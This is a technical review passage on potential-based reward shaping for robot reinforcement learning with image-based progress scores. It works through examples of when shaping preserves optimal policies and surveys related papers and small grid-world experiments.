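Over a chunk of k steps, the discounted single-step shaping terms add up to γ^k Φ(s_{t+k}) − Φ(s_t), where Φ is the progress model's score. The model therefore only has to score the chunk's first and last frames. An episode can end partway through a chunk, so k must be the number of steps the robot actually carried out. The critic has to discount by the same γ^k.

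Using plain γ in the shaping term is an easy mistake. If the critic discounts by 0.99^25 per chunk but the shaping term uses 0.99, a hand that hovers at a score of 0.8 loses only 0.008 per chunk. Its discounted total is −0.036, instead of the −0.8 it would be if the discounts matched. Trying to open the drawer earns p − 0.8, so it is better than hovering only if p is above 0.76. With five-step chunks, the threshold would be about 0.64.

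### What the camera does not show

Krack and colleagues use their image-based score as a potential but warn that the theorem does not strictly apply, because an image shows only part of the state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar reach the opposite conclusion for an agent that sees only a small area around itself. They point out that the shaping terms cancel along every path, regardless of what the policy could see. Apart from the small time-limit term, a policy's average shaped return is therefore its average ordinary return minus the average of Φ(s₀). Policies cannot influence where their attempts start, so this last average is the same for all of them and their ranking does not change.

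Khabibullaev and Dandekar are right about the ranking. If the cameras are fixed and the network always gives the same output for the same image, the full state determines the image, which determines the score. The score is therefore a function of the state, though it can't distinguish states that look alike. Krack and colleagues worry that two states can differ in an important way and still get the same score. That makes the potential less informative, but the 1999 theorem holds for any function of the state. Their experiments fit this description particularly well because the policies receive the positions of the robot and the objects from the simulator, and only the reward model uses images.

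A coarse score can still fail to guide the robot. Suppose the gripper hides its own fingers, and the model outputs 0.7 whether or not they have closed on the handle. Closing them is an essential step, but its shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.007. The same pull from the same image then earns 0.99 × 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.092 if the fingers are closed and the drawer moves, but −0.007 if they are open.

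The more serious difficulty arises when the score contains information the learner lacks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potential depends on the agent's position on the full map, but the policy and the critic receive only the local view, so the critic has to learn V − Φ without being able to compute Φ.

For example, suppose the critic receives the same input in two situations that are equally close to success, but the potential is 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. If the robot visits both equally often, the critic learns a single value of −0.5 for the shared view. An action that leads to the first situation then seems to gain 0.99 × (0.7 − 0.5), about 0.2, and an action that leads to the second seems to lose the same amount. Over a whole attempt, the 0.7 would be subtracted again and the advantage would vanish, but a critic that updates from one step to the next does not account for this. Shaping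 preserves the ranking of policies by their true returns, but the learning algorithm still forms a preference that the task does not justify.

One solution is to give the policy and critic the same images as the progress model, so that they have everything the score depends on. Another is to give the critic the score itself as an extra input. In the example, it would then learn −0.7 for one situation and −0.3 for the other, and both errors would be zero. A third is to learn from the rewards of complete attempts, which avoids the critic's error, but the results of single attempts vary more. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test giving the missing information to the critic directly, so their experiments cannot separate its effect from that of the shaping reward.

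Krack and colleagues suggest giving the reward model a memory, or letting it see the whole attempt. The score could then depend on a belief state, which assigns a probability to each hidden possibility given everything observed so far. For example, if the gripper has just been commanded to close and its motor has met resistance, the belief state might assign a 90 percent probability to the fingers holding the handle. Krack and colleagues cite Eck and others as showing that potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee when the potential is a function of such beliefs. Bahrpeyma notes that this result concerns planning over a limited number of steps, not reinforcement learning in general.

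### Scores that depend on the past

The model by Nie and colleagues receives the task instruction, the first image of the attempt, the latest five images and sometimes a picture of the goal. Because the input includes earlier images, two attempts can reach the same drawer position with different scores, perhaps 0.60 after a smooth pull and 0.55 after a slip.

*Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that such a potential is still safe. If h_t is the list of states visited up to time t, the shaping term becomes

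F = γΦ(h_{t+1}) − Φ(h_t).

The terms still cancel because the history on arrival at one step is also the history on departure at the next. That history is already fixed when the agent chooses an action, so Φ(h_t) is again the same for every action. Reusing one score for both arrival and departure still matters, because if the software calls the model twice for the same moment with different sets of earlier frames, the two scores may not match.

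A critic that receives only the current image has the same problem as with a hidden position, because it cannot determine whether the score is 0.60 or 0.55. In Nie and colleagues' simulated experiments, the progress model uses the first image and the five latest images from the main camera, while the policy receives the current views from two cameras and the robot's joint readings. The five images cover a short time, so the mismatch is probably small. It can be much larger when the score depends on everything since the start of the attempt.

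### Models that compare two frames

Some progress models output the change in progress between two frames instead of a score for each frame. These changes are not guaranteed to cancel when the robot returns to where it started, which is a problem if they are used directly as the reward.

Suppose the robot pushes a drawer back and forth, and the model outputs +0.05 for each movement forward and −0.04 for each movement back. At γ = 0.99, one loop is worth 0.05 − 0.99 × 0.04 = 0.0104. Repeated forever, it is worth

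0.0104 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.52.

The success reward is 1, so rocking the drawer is worth more than an attempt with an even chance of success. Most of that value comes from an error of only 0.01 in the model's output for the backward movement. If the model had output −0.05 for that movement, rocking the drawer endlessly would be worth about 0.025.

The "hops" used by Tan and colleagues would fail this test even if the model were perfect, because a gain and the loss that reverses it have different denominators. Moving from 0.4 to 0.7 is a hop of 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, while falling back to 0.4 is a hop of −0.3/0.7, or −0.43. A policy rewarded with raw hops could repeat this loop for a total of about 3.8, far more than the reward for success.

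The remedy is to keep one running score for the attempt and add each predicted change to it. The shaping reward is then γ times the new score minus the old one. In the drawer example, a score that starts at 0.50 goes to 0.55, 0.51, 0.56, 0.52 and so on. With γ = 0.99, the first loop gives a reward of 0.99 × 0.55 − 0.50 = 0.0445 on the way out and 0.99 × 0.51 − 0.55 = −0.0451 on the way back, for a total of −0.0006. The model is still wrong by 0.01 per loop, but each error now stays in the running score, which the next step subtracts.

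Hops first have to be converted back into changes in the score. A forward hop H changes the running score P by (1 − P)H, and a backward hop changes it by PH. This conversion also keeps the score bounded. A hop of 0.5 from a score of 0.4 gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. The hop of −0.43 then returns the score to 0.4, so the score changes from the two perfect predictions cancel.

But a running score depends on the whole path, and its errors build up. After 50 loops of pushing the drawer back and forth, the score in the example would have risen from 0.5 to 1 with the drawer no further open. Shaping would no longer reward rocking the drawer, but the score would also have stopped being a useful guide. Tan and colleagues reduce this drift by averaging in estimates measured from the starting and goal images, since the errors in those estimates do not accumulate from one frame to the next.

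They also describe a more cautious update for unfamiliar situations. It compares the estimate measured from the start with the one measured from the goal, and gives the new evidence less weight when they disagree. The weight is

w = exp(−αD²),

where D is the difference between the two estimates divided by their mean, and α controls how strongly the update reacts. The new score is the old one plus w/2 times the sum of two numbers, the latest predicted change and the gap between the mean estimate and the old score. Suppose the old score is 0.5, the latest hop adds 0.1, and the two estimates are 0.9 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6 and D is 1. With α = 1, the score rises by only about 0.04, compared with 0.1 if both estimates had been 0.6. The guarantee doesn't depend on these details, because any procedure that produces one bounded number for each moment of the history can serve as a potential.

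### Retraining the model during learning

A fixed model may give poor scores in situations the policy reaches only later, so some designers keep training it. Müller and Kudenko use a small vision-language model to compare pairs of images from the robot's attempts and pick the one closer to the goal. A second network learns a score from these comparisons, and both the comparisons and its training continue as the policy improves.

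The original theorem assumes a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko extended it in 2012 to a potential that changes with time, which *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) writes as Φ(s, t). The shaping term becomes

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s).

When the agent reaches a new state, the current version of the model scores it. The software subtracts that same score on the next step, even if a newer version is available by then. The terms therefore cancel as they do with a fixed potential. The potentials must remain bounded, and the terminal rule still applies.

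If the model is updated during an attempt, it is an error to score both states of a step with the current version. Suppose the robot arrives in a state that the old model scores at 0.8, and an update then lowers the score to 0.72. The software adds 0.99 × 0.8 when the robot arrives and subtracts 0.99 × 0.72 when it leaves, both discounted to the time of the arrival, so about 0.08 remains in the total. A model that lowers the scores of the policy's own frames as training goes on, like the one by Ayalew and colleagues, would leave such a surplus at every update if a designer used it as a potential in this way. Updating only between attempts removes the problem, because each attempt then has one fixed potential.

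Fading out the shaping reward during training also needs care. Multiplying the whole difference by a fixed weight β is harmless, because βΦ is also a potential. If β changes during an attempt, the correct term is γβ_{t+1}Φ(s′) − β_tΦ(s). Multiplying the whole difference by the current β instead leaves a small surplus at each step while β is falling.

Müller and Kudenko's score depends on images that earlier policies collected, so the policy indirectly helps shape its own future rewards. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem applies to a state that includes everything the potential depends on, which here would include the model's weights and training data. Bahrpeyma therefore does not accept that a method whose potential depends on the learner automatically preserves the original task's optimal policies. Freezing the model during each attempt avoids most of this problem in practice, because the policy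 then can't change the potential during an attempt. Nie and colleagues freeze their model for the whole of policy learning.

### Reusing stored experience

Robot time is expensive, so many algorithms store each transition and learn from it repeatedly. If the progress model changes, the software can either keep the stored shaping rewards from older versions or recompute them with the current one.

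Recomputing stored rewards is safe if it updates both scores in each transition. Every stored reward then contains γΦ_m(s′) − Φ_m(s), where m is the current version of the model, and the original theorem for fixed potentials applies until the next update. If the software refreshes only the arrival score, the shaping terms no longer cancel. Suppose the old model gave hovering at the handle a score of 0.8 and the new one gives it 0.9, with γ = 0.99. When both scores come from the same model, the shaping reward for hovering is −0.008 per step under the old model or −0.009 under the new one. With a new arrival score and an old departure score, it is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.091 per step, a discounted total of 9.1 over an infinite horizon.

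Müller and Kudenko recompute the stored shaping rewards after each update and cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem to guarantee that shaping preserves the optimal policies. Bahrpeyma objects that their description leaves unclear whether they refresh both scores, and marks the guarantee as unverified. The most natural reading of their algorithm is that they refresh both. If so, the guarantee holds after each update, but it follows from the 1999 theorem for fixed potentials rather than the theorem they cite.

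If the original rewards are kept, errors that the model has since corrected remain in the old transitions until those are deleted. Keeping the rewards seems more faithful to the time-dependent theorem, which holds along each attempt as it happened. However, a learning algorithm draws individual transitions from many attempts and connects them through the critic. Suppose an early model wrongly gave a state a score of 0.9, and a later version corrects this to 0.3. An old transition into the state still contains 0.99 × 0.9, while the critic has learned from newer transitions to subtract only 0.3. The action in the old transition therefore looks about 0.59 too good.

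Recomputing both scores prevents this, but it requires storing the images and running the model on them again. The critic also has to adjust after every model update, since its target shifts from V − Φ_old to V − Φ_new. Bahrpeyma suggests either updating the model only at set intervals and emptying the storage each time, which wastes experience, or limiting how fast the scores can change. The review found no controlled study that compares these options.

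Algorithms that learn only from fresh attempts, such as PPO, avoid the storage problem. They still have to adapt to a changing reward, and any algorithm that adds up rewards over several steps needs consistent scores across those steps.

### Clipping and normalising rewards

Reinforcement-learning software often limits the size of each reward to keep training stable. This can undo the cancellation, because progress tends to come in smaller steps than setbacks. Suppose a robot lifts a cup towards a shelf in eight steps, each raising the score by 0.1, then drops it, and the score returns to 0. The drop should give a shaping reward of −0.8, but if the software limits shaping rewards to between −0.2 and 0.2, it gives only −0.2. At γ = 0.99, lifting and dropping the cup forever then earns a discounted shaping return of about 6.4. Ignoring all negative changes would raise that return further, and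 ignoring small changes to suppress noise can fail in a similar way.

Clipping the score itself is safe because the clipped score is still a potential. Nie and colleagues clip the outputs of two other progress models they use for comparison to between 0 and 1 before calculating the difference.

Normalisation divides rewards by a running estimate of their typical size. Dividing the success and shaping rewards by the same constant doesn't change the best policy. But a running estimate changes over time, so the software may divide a score by one number when adding it and by a slightly different number when subtracting it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's training software normalises rewards, so they describe shaped and unshaped learning as approximately equivalent in their experiments. The discrepancy should be small once the estimate has settled, but it can be larger early in training or when the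 first successes suddenly change the scale.

Some forms of normalisation also subtract the average reward. Subtracting an average of −0.008 adds 0.008 to every step. A robot that never finishes collects this forever, for a discounted total of 0.8, while an attempt that ends early collects very little. Dividing by a scale without subtracting an average avoids this incentive not to finish. Bahrpeyma also recommends tracking the success reward and the shaping reward separately, since normalising their sum can change how much each one counts during training.

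## Proofs and tests for visual bonuses that are not potential differences

Many systems use the reward r + wB at each step, where B is a visual score between 0 and 1 and w is a fixed weight, without subtracting the previous score. No theorem guarantees that an auxiliary bonus is safe at every weight, but a short calculation gives a weight small enough to be safe.

### The safe weight

Over an endless attempt, the discounted total of B is at least 0 and at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). The bonus can therefore shift the comparison between two policies by at most w/(1 − γ). If the better policy leads by Δ under the task reward, it stays ahead whenever

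w < Δ(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, protecting a gap of 0.1 requires a weight below 0.001. A limit of 100 steps raises the safe weight only to about 0.0016, because the bonus can still total 63w.

Smaller gaps need smaller weights. Opening a drawer at step 51 instead of step 50 lowers the return by about 0.006, so the bound for that gap is 0.00006. This is too strict in practice, because two policies that differ by one step produce almost the same images and collect almost the same bonus. But the bound is realistic for a policy that stalls near the goal. The threshold for the hand hovering at the drawer handle was about 0.013, and the bound for its gap of 1 is 0.01.

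The policy may learn very little from a bonus this small. At w = 0.001, a robot that moves from a score of 0.2 to 0.8 and stays there gains 0.0006 per step, or 0.06 in total. A neural network that estimates values between 0 and 1 can easily be wrong by more than that, and the policy then follows the errors. Before the first success the bonus is the only reward, so software that rescales rewards can make it larger, but this also magnifies the noise in the score. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the usual practice of lowering the weight until the bad behaviour stops, and warns that this can make the bonus much less useful without guaranteeing the optimal policy.

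Potential-based shaping gives all failed attempts the same total reward. People accept the risk of larger bonuses because these give near misses a higher total, even after the critic has learned to predict the bonus. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* argues that this lasting incentive is essential for tasks where success is very rare. Some designers also want the bonus to change the optimal policy, because their task reward accepts behaviour that looks wrong to a person.

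### Fading the bonus out

One way to have both would be to convert the bonus into a potential. Harutyunyan and others proposed such a conversion in 2015. Their method learns a second value function Φ(s, a) from the negative of the bonus, and pays γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −B + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the payment is simply B. The learner receives the original bonus in the notation of a potential.

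Harutyunyan and others argued that shaping would preserve the optimal policy if Φ started at zero, because shaped and unshaped values would then be equal. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) showed in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this argument is wrong because the two values differ by the current Φ, not the initial one. The current Φ depends on the action, so it can change which action looks best.

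Their counterexample is a two-by-two grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, γ is 0.3, and a bad adviser gives a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, finishing is worth 1, while stepping away and coming back forever earns the adviser's reward on every other step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.3²), or about 1.10. So if the converted bonus ends up equal to the advice, the learner should prefer to walk back and forth. In the experiments, the converted bonus kept the learner from the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help.

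Behboudian and colleagues repaired the method by adding the current Φ back whenever the learner chooses an action. The repaired version found the optimal policy despite the bad adviser, but with a good adviser it learned more slowly than a learner with no advice. Good advice makes Φ more and more negative during training, so the amount added back is lower than the amount that shaped the earlier rewards, and this discourages the advised actions.

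They then proposed a simpler method, policy-invariant explicit shaping. The learner estimates the task's values from the task reward alone and keeps a separate estimate of the advice's long-term value. It chooses the action with the highest

task value + ξ × advice value,

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. From then on the advice has no influence. The guarantee assumes that enough training and exploration remain after that point to correct whatever the advice has taught.

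The method found the optimal policy with the bad adviser and sped up learning with good advice, in both a 20-by-20 grid and a task of balancing a pole on a cart. But the best fading time depended on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad adviser and C = 50 for the good one. A designer with a new visual score usually doesn't know whether its advice is good or bad.

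Fading can also remove help that the policy still needs. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* tested fading in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are extremely rare. The bonus rewarded unfamiliar screens, and its weight fell to zero halfway through training. The game score rose well at first, but it dropped sharply as the bonus approached zero and never recovered, even though the reward is safe in theory once the bonus is gone. Because this bonus rewarded exploration rather than progress, a robot that already succeeds regularly may lose less when its bonus fades.

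### Paying the bonus now and subtracting it later

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* keeps the bonus throughout training but cancels it within each attempt. In the basic version, the learner receives every bonus as usual until the last step, which subtracts the discounted total of those bonuses. The bonuses then add nothing to the attempt's total discounted reward, so they can't change the best policy. The proof requires that no bonus depends on later actions. A score computed only from current and past frames meets this condition.

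A bonus that is always taken back can still guide the learner because the deduction comes only at the end. The learner gets the bonus immediately but needs many attempts to connect it with the deduction, and until then it follows the bonus. In a small grid task and a cliff-walking task, the method kept the learner from settling on a suboptimal policy, and in some cases it sped up training.

Discounting makes a late deduction very large. If an attempt's bonuses have a discounted total of 1, the deduction at γ = 0.99 is about 150 after 500 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are long, learners trained this way never scored any points.

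A more general version subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay of D steps, enlarged by a factor of 1/γ^D. Short delays worked best in the game, and the researchers chose D = 1 for their main comparison. For a visual score, that choice leads back to a familiar formula. If the bonus on arrival in s′ is wB(s′), subtracting the previous bonus gives

wB(s′) − wB(s)/γ = (w/γ)[γB(s′) − B(s)].

This is potential-based shaping with the visual score as the potential, apart from a constant for the starting state. A longer delay maintains the pressure for longer but increases the deduction.

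### Correcting the bonus with learned values

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* keeps the bonus in the total reward and changes it only where it would reverse a preference based on the task reward. The critic estimates the task reward and the bonus separately. If an action looks worse than the current policy for the task, the method lowers the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good, the method raises the bonus only as much as needed to keep the action from looking worse overall.

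For example, suppose the current policy yields 0.60 in task reward and 2.00 in future bonuses, for a total of 2.60. Another action yields only 0.55 in task reward, but bonuses of 0.50 now and 2.10 later bring its total to 3.15. The method subtracts slightly more than 0.55 from the immediate bonus, making it just under −0.05, so the action's total falls just below the current policy's. The method does not change bonuses that agree with the task.

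The proof assumes that the value estimates are correct and that training never settles on a policy when changing one action in one state would give a strictly preferable one. The first assumption is harder to meet, especially early in training. If the robot has never succeeded, the critic has no basis for rating one action worse for the task than another.

The best version in the game therefore raised the correction gradually from zero at the start to full strength at the end. Over 20 runs, it scored significantly higher than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038), while the versions that subtracted the bonus after one step scored significantly lower. This supports the argument for lasting pressure, but it comes from one game and one kind of bonus.

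### Video guidance with a moving standard

In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a lasting bonus for visual guidance. They object to the usual practice of adding a vision-language model's score to the task reward because this can change the optimal policy. Their reward is also a weighted sum, but they designed the visual term to weaken as the robot's behaviour improves.

The system films one in nine attempts from one of four directions, chosen at random. A pretrained model compares 64-frame clips with a description such as "a humanoid robot running". A smaller network then learns to score the robot's state, including its joint angles, so that its ranking of attempts agrees with the ranking of the videos. This saves rendering a video at every training step. The system also keeps the ten best-scoring sequences so far as a reference set. The reward in state s is

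r + w · E[log σ(f(s) − f(s′))],

where f is the learned score, s′ is a state from the reference set, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1.

When the robot's score equals the reference set's, the visual term is log σ(0), or about −0.69, although Luo and colleagues write that it approaches zero once the robot matches the reference set. Since f lies between −1 and 1, the term ranges from −2.13 to −0.13. The incentive to raise the score does weaken, but the term's slope falls only from 0.88 at the bottom of the range to 0.5 at equal scores. If an attempt can end early, a constant of −0.69 also makes ending it more attractive, because it subtracts 0.35 per step at w = 0.5, the largest weight they tried. The conference slides for *MVR* report that the visual reward decayed to 23 percent of its initial value, so some influence remained, and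 the construction does not guarantee the task's optimal policy.

The training results are mostly favorable. In nine simulated humanoid tasks with three runs each, the method had the highest average return on five. Its return on walking was 927 out of 1,000, compared with 511 for the same learning algorithm with the task reward alone. In ten manipulation tasks with five runs each, the average success rate was 54 percent, compared with 44 percent. The visual term lowered the average return on stair climbing from 283 to 209 and the average success rate on pushing a block backwards from 60 to 50 percent. Luo and colleagues count four tasks on which their method did worse, and acknowledge that the combined reward may compromise the task reward.

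A plain image bonus did far more damage in one case. When Luo and colleagues added the similarity between single images and the task description, the return for running fell from 648 to 15. Their explanation is that one pose matches the word "running" best, so the bonus rewards holding that pose instead of alternating the legs. The same kind of bonus raised the return for balancing on a board from 257 to 654, where holding a pose is the task. (They left out RL-VLM-F, another source of visual bonuses, because it repeatedly queries large proprietary models.)

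One of their tasks also shows why a designer might want to change the optimum. The reward for sitting down is high whenever the robot is close to the chair, even if it is perched on the edge or sitting on a chair leg. The visual term gives these poses a lower score. A potential difference could steer the robot away from them during learning, but if the task reward were highest for such a pose, ruling it out would require a term that changes the optimum.

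### Grading failed attempts

*SRPO* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a visual score only to rank failures. It trains a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements.

Their method encodes the video of each attempt with V-JEPA 2, a model pretrained to predict what happens in videos. It groups the successful attempts from the current training batch into clusters and measures how far each failed attempt is from the nearest cluster centre. Clusters matter because a task may have several good solutions, and a failure should count as close if it resembles any of them. A successful attempt then earns exactly 1, and a failed one earns

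0.8 × σ((average distance − its distance)/spread),

where the average and the spread come from the failed attempts. Since σ is always below 1, no failure can earn 0.8 or more. An average failure earns 0.4, and one that is two standard deviations closer than average earns about 0.70.

This ceiling keeps every failure below every success, but it does not rank all policies correctly. Suppose a cautious policy always fails with a grade of 0.70, while a bold policy earns 1 on the 60 percent of attempts that succeed and 0.10 on the rest. The bold policy averages 0.64, so training favors the cautious policy, which never succeeds. The problem disappears if some policy can succeed every time, because that policy earns the maximum of 1 on every attempt and any policy that sometimes fails averages less.

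The learning algorithm also changes the size of the signal. For each attempt in a group of eight, it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. Suppose one attempt succeeds and earns 1, while the seven failures earn from 0.15 to 0.65, with an average of 0.4. The group average is 0.475, so training reinforces the failure that earned 0.65 about a third as strongly as the success. With a success-only reward, training would discourage all seven failures equally.

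Fei and colleagues tested five values for the ceiling. The best was 0.8, followed by 1.0, 0.5, 0.3 and 0. This is their most direct evidence that grading helps, since a ceiling of 0 is the success-only reward. Because 0.8 beat 1.0, the results also suggest that leaving a gap between the best failure and a success is useful, although 1.0 still beat 0.5 and 0.3.

On LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, training raised the success rate of a policy that started with one demonstration per task from 48.9 to 99.2 percent. The gain was largest on the long tasks, from 17.3 to 98.6 percent. A policy this reliable nearly meets the condition under which the grading is safe. The method needs successes to compare with, and a starting policy that succeeds about half the time supplies plenty of them. Replacing the policy's own successes with 50 fixed expert demonstrations per task gave a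 lower final success rate, even after about 1.4 times as many training steps.

Fei and colleagues also tried the visual score on a physical robot arm, using recorded data instead of live practice and weighting actions by the gain in progress at each step. Relative to imitation learning, success rates rose on average by 67 percent for one kind of policy and 87 percent for the other. This version did not use the ceiling, so the experiment did not test its effect.

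### Milestones that a late failure cannot erase

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) aim for a bonus that has a lasting effect but, like potential-based shaping, is guaranteed not to change the optimal policy. They object that under ordinary potential-based shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment gets nearly the same return as one that never grasped it. They call this "potential collapse" and blame it for unstable training in long tasks.

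Their remedy records the highest level of progress so far. Suppose there are four milestones, at scores of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, each worth 0.25. A robot that lifts a cup to a score of 0.8 has reached three, and keeps them if the cup falls. With m for the number of milestones reached and Ψ(m) for their total worth, the reward is

r + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + [γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)].

At γ = 0.99, dropping the cup from 0.8 to 0 costs 0.8 through the ordinary potential, but less than 0.01 through the milestones.

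Xu and colleagues prove that this preserves the optimal policy. They treat m, the number of milestones, as part of the state, which makes Φ + Ψ an ordinary potential. Since m does not affect the success reward or how the robot and the cup move, the best action without shaping is the same for every m.

But the same proof shows that the milestone terms cancel too. With the potential set to zero at the end, the last step subtracts the full 0.75, so the robot that dropped the cup has the same total as the one that never touched it. Keeping the milestones at the end would distinguish the two failures by leaving about 0.27 in the total after 100 steps, but like any leftover score, it would break the guarantee.

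Milestones can change the course of learning. They give a larger reward when the robot first reaches a new level, and the learner may follow these rewards before its critic has learned that they cancel. As with other scores that depend on the past, the policy and the critic should receive m as an input. Milestones also make the reward more sensitive to a single bad score. If the model wrongly outputs 0.8 for one frame, three milestones are used up, and the robot gets no milestone reward when it actually lifts the cup.

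In their system, the potential is a short program that works on tracked points in the video. A language model writes the program, and a numerical search adjusts its constants to fit five demonstrations. In simulation, policies trained with the resulting reward succeeded 96 percent of the time on four simple tasks. On four difficult tasks, they succeeded 42 percent of the time, nearly double the rate of the best alternative. The alternatives included a success-only reward.

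The same pattern appeared on a physical arm. After 20 minutes of training, policies trained with the new method opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 trials of each task, while policies trained on success alone never completed either task. Policies trained with another learned reward model matched the new method's results after 40 minutes. On a longer task, unscrewing a light bulb, the new method succeeded in 9 of 20 trials after an hour, and the other two methods succeeded in none. Each comparison replaces the entire reward, so the gains may come as much from a more accurate potential as from the milestones.

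## Small-scale experiments on how potentials affect learning

When an experiment replaces the whole reward, as several of the robot comparisons above did, nobody can tell which part of the new reward helped. Small simulated rooms allow a cleaner test. In November 2026, Khabibullaev and Dandekar reported 160 training runs in which only the reward differed. All runs used the PPO learning algorithm with the same settings. They also pre-registered their main comparisons, fixing the conditions, measures and statistical tests before the runs began. This keeps researchers from reporting only the comparisons that came out well.

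### Two rooms with one opening

The rooms come from MiniGrid, the Farama Foundation's collection of grid tasks. An agent starts in one corner of a 9-by-9 grid and has to reach the opposite corner by turning and stepping forward. A barrier with a single opening crosses the room, and the layout changes every episode. The barrier is a wall in SimpleCrossing and lava in LavaCrossing, where stepping into it ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal after n steps gives a reward of 1 − 0.9n/324, and an episode can last at most 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7×7 or 5×5 cells.

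Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared this task reward alone with two potentials. The first is −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its starting value. The second is −b/B, where b is the length of the shortest path around the barrier and B is its starting value. Both rise from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps.

With the task reward alone, lava was a serious danger only early in training. In the first 50,000 steps, 61 percent of episodes ended in it. By about 100,000 steps, the agent had learned to avoid the lava but not to find the opening. Most failures after that were timeouts, and in 88 percent of the timeouts the agent had never crossed the barrier.

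The two potentials give shaping rewards of opposite sign for a step towards the opening. Suppose the agent stands beside the lava, two columns and four rows from the goal, and the opening is three cells away in the wrong direction. A step towards the opening increases the straight-line distance to the goal, so the straight-line potential gives a shaping reward of −0.06. The same step shortens the remaining path from 12 cells to 11, so the shortest-path potential gives +0.09.

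The main measure was the area under the success curve, which is the average success rate over all of training. The table gives its mean for each condition and, in brackets, the number of runs out of ten that never learned the task.

| Room and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7×7 | 0.56 (1) | 0.45 (3) | 0.84 (0) |
| LavaCrossing, 5×5 | 0.44 (2) | 0.45 (1) | 0.79 (0) |
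| SimpleCrossing, 7×7 | 0.89 (0) | 0.90 (0) | 0.88 (0) |
| SimpleCrossing, 5×5 | 0.94 (0) | 0.82 (0) | 0.65 (3) |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the task reward alone by 0.27 with the larger view and 0.35 with the smaller one. After correction for multiple comparisons, the first result is only just significant (p = 0.0499), but the second is much clearer (p = 0.007). The shortest-path potential also beat the straight-line potential, by 0.39 and 0.34 respectively. The straight-line potential did not beat the task reward with either view.

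SimpleCrossing left little room for improvement. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential lowered the average success rate by 0.12 (p = 0.002). Khabibullaev and Dandekar give this pre-registered result little attention, but it is their clearest evidence that a potential can slow learning without changing the optimal policy.

They had also planned to test whether shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They measured the number of steps from the barrier to the goal in successful episodes and found no detectable difference. That stretch is only 6 to 14 steps long, so the test could easily have missed an effect.

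Everything except the reward stayed the same, so the differences must come from the reward. However, the potentials were computed from exact positions on a map. A potential learned from images, like the one by Müller and Kudenko, can also be wrong or noisy, and these experiments did not measure how much that matters. The distinction between shortest-path and straight-line distance probably also applies to learned potentials. A clock-labelled progress model resembles the shortest-path potential, since its labels follow a route that worked. A score for how much an image resembles the goal is closer to the straight-line potential, because a cup pressed against the outside of a glass cabinet may look almost put away.

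### More deaths early in training

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's results on deaths and loops are exploratory, as is their whole experiment with a shifted potential, but they pre-registered the comparisons of average success rates between the other rewards. During the first 500,000 steps with the 7×7 view, 22.5 percent of episodes ended in lava under the task reward alone, compared with 28.9 percent with the shortest-path potential and 53.3 percent with the straight-line potential. With the 5×5 view, the figures were 18.7, 43.0 and 58.2 percent, respectively.

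Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted more deaths, because the agent earns −Φ(s) for stepping into any terminal state, which is positive when the potential is negative. Under the straight-line potential, the agent beside the lava in the example would earn 0.53 for the fatal step, far more than for any other step.

The size of the reward can't fully explain the deaths, though. In the same cell, the shortest-path potential is −1, so the reward for the fatal step is 1.00, nearly twice as much as under the straight-line potential. Yet fewer agents died under the shortest-path potential, probably because of where they spent their time. The straight-line potential draws agents up against the lava wherever the goal is on the other side, while the shortest-path potential draws them along the lava to the opening.

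To make the lava less attractive, Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava, but the success curve barely changed and 56.3 percent of early episodes still ended in lava. The deterrent is weak because, under the shaping formula, the agent loses about 0.118 on arriving next to the lava and gets it back on leaving, even if it leaves by stepping into the lava. The change also penalises the only safe route, because the opening is next to lava.

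With a progress score between 0 and 1, every ending brings a penalty instead, so the increase in deaths is a reason for caution with negative potentials, not with visual progress scores in general. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not try a positive potential in the lava room, so their results don't show whether one would reduce early deaths.

### Paying for gains and ignoring losses

For another 20 runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the straight-line distance in a form that does not telescope. The bonus was

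max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)),

which pays for every step towards the goal and charges nothing for steps away from it. None of the 20 runs learned the task. In the pre-registered comparisons, the average success rate was 0.90 lower than with the straight-line potential on SimpleCrossing and 0.45 lower on LavaCrossing.

The failure is the same as that of the bicycle riding in circles. On any closed loop, the gains in potential equal the losses, so a bonus that counts only the gains pays half the total movement of the potential on every lap. The simplest loop takes six actions: a step forward, two turns, a step back and two more turns. Each lap pays up to 0.118, so repeating it forever is worth

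0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

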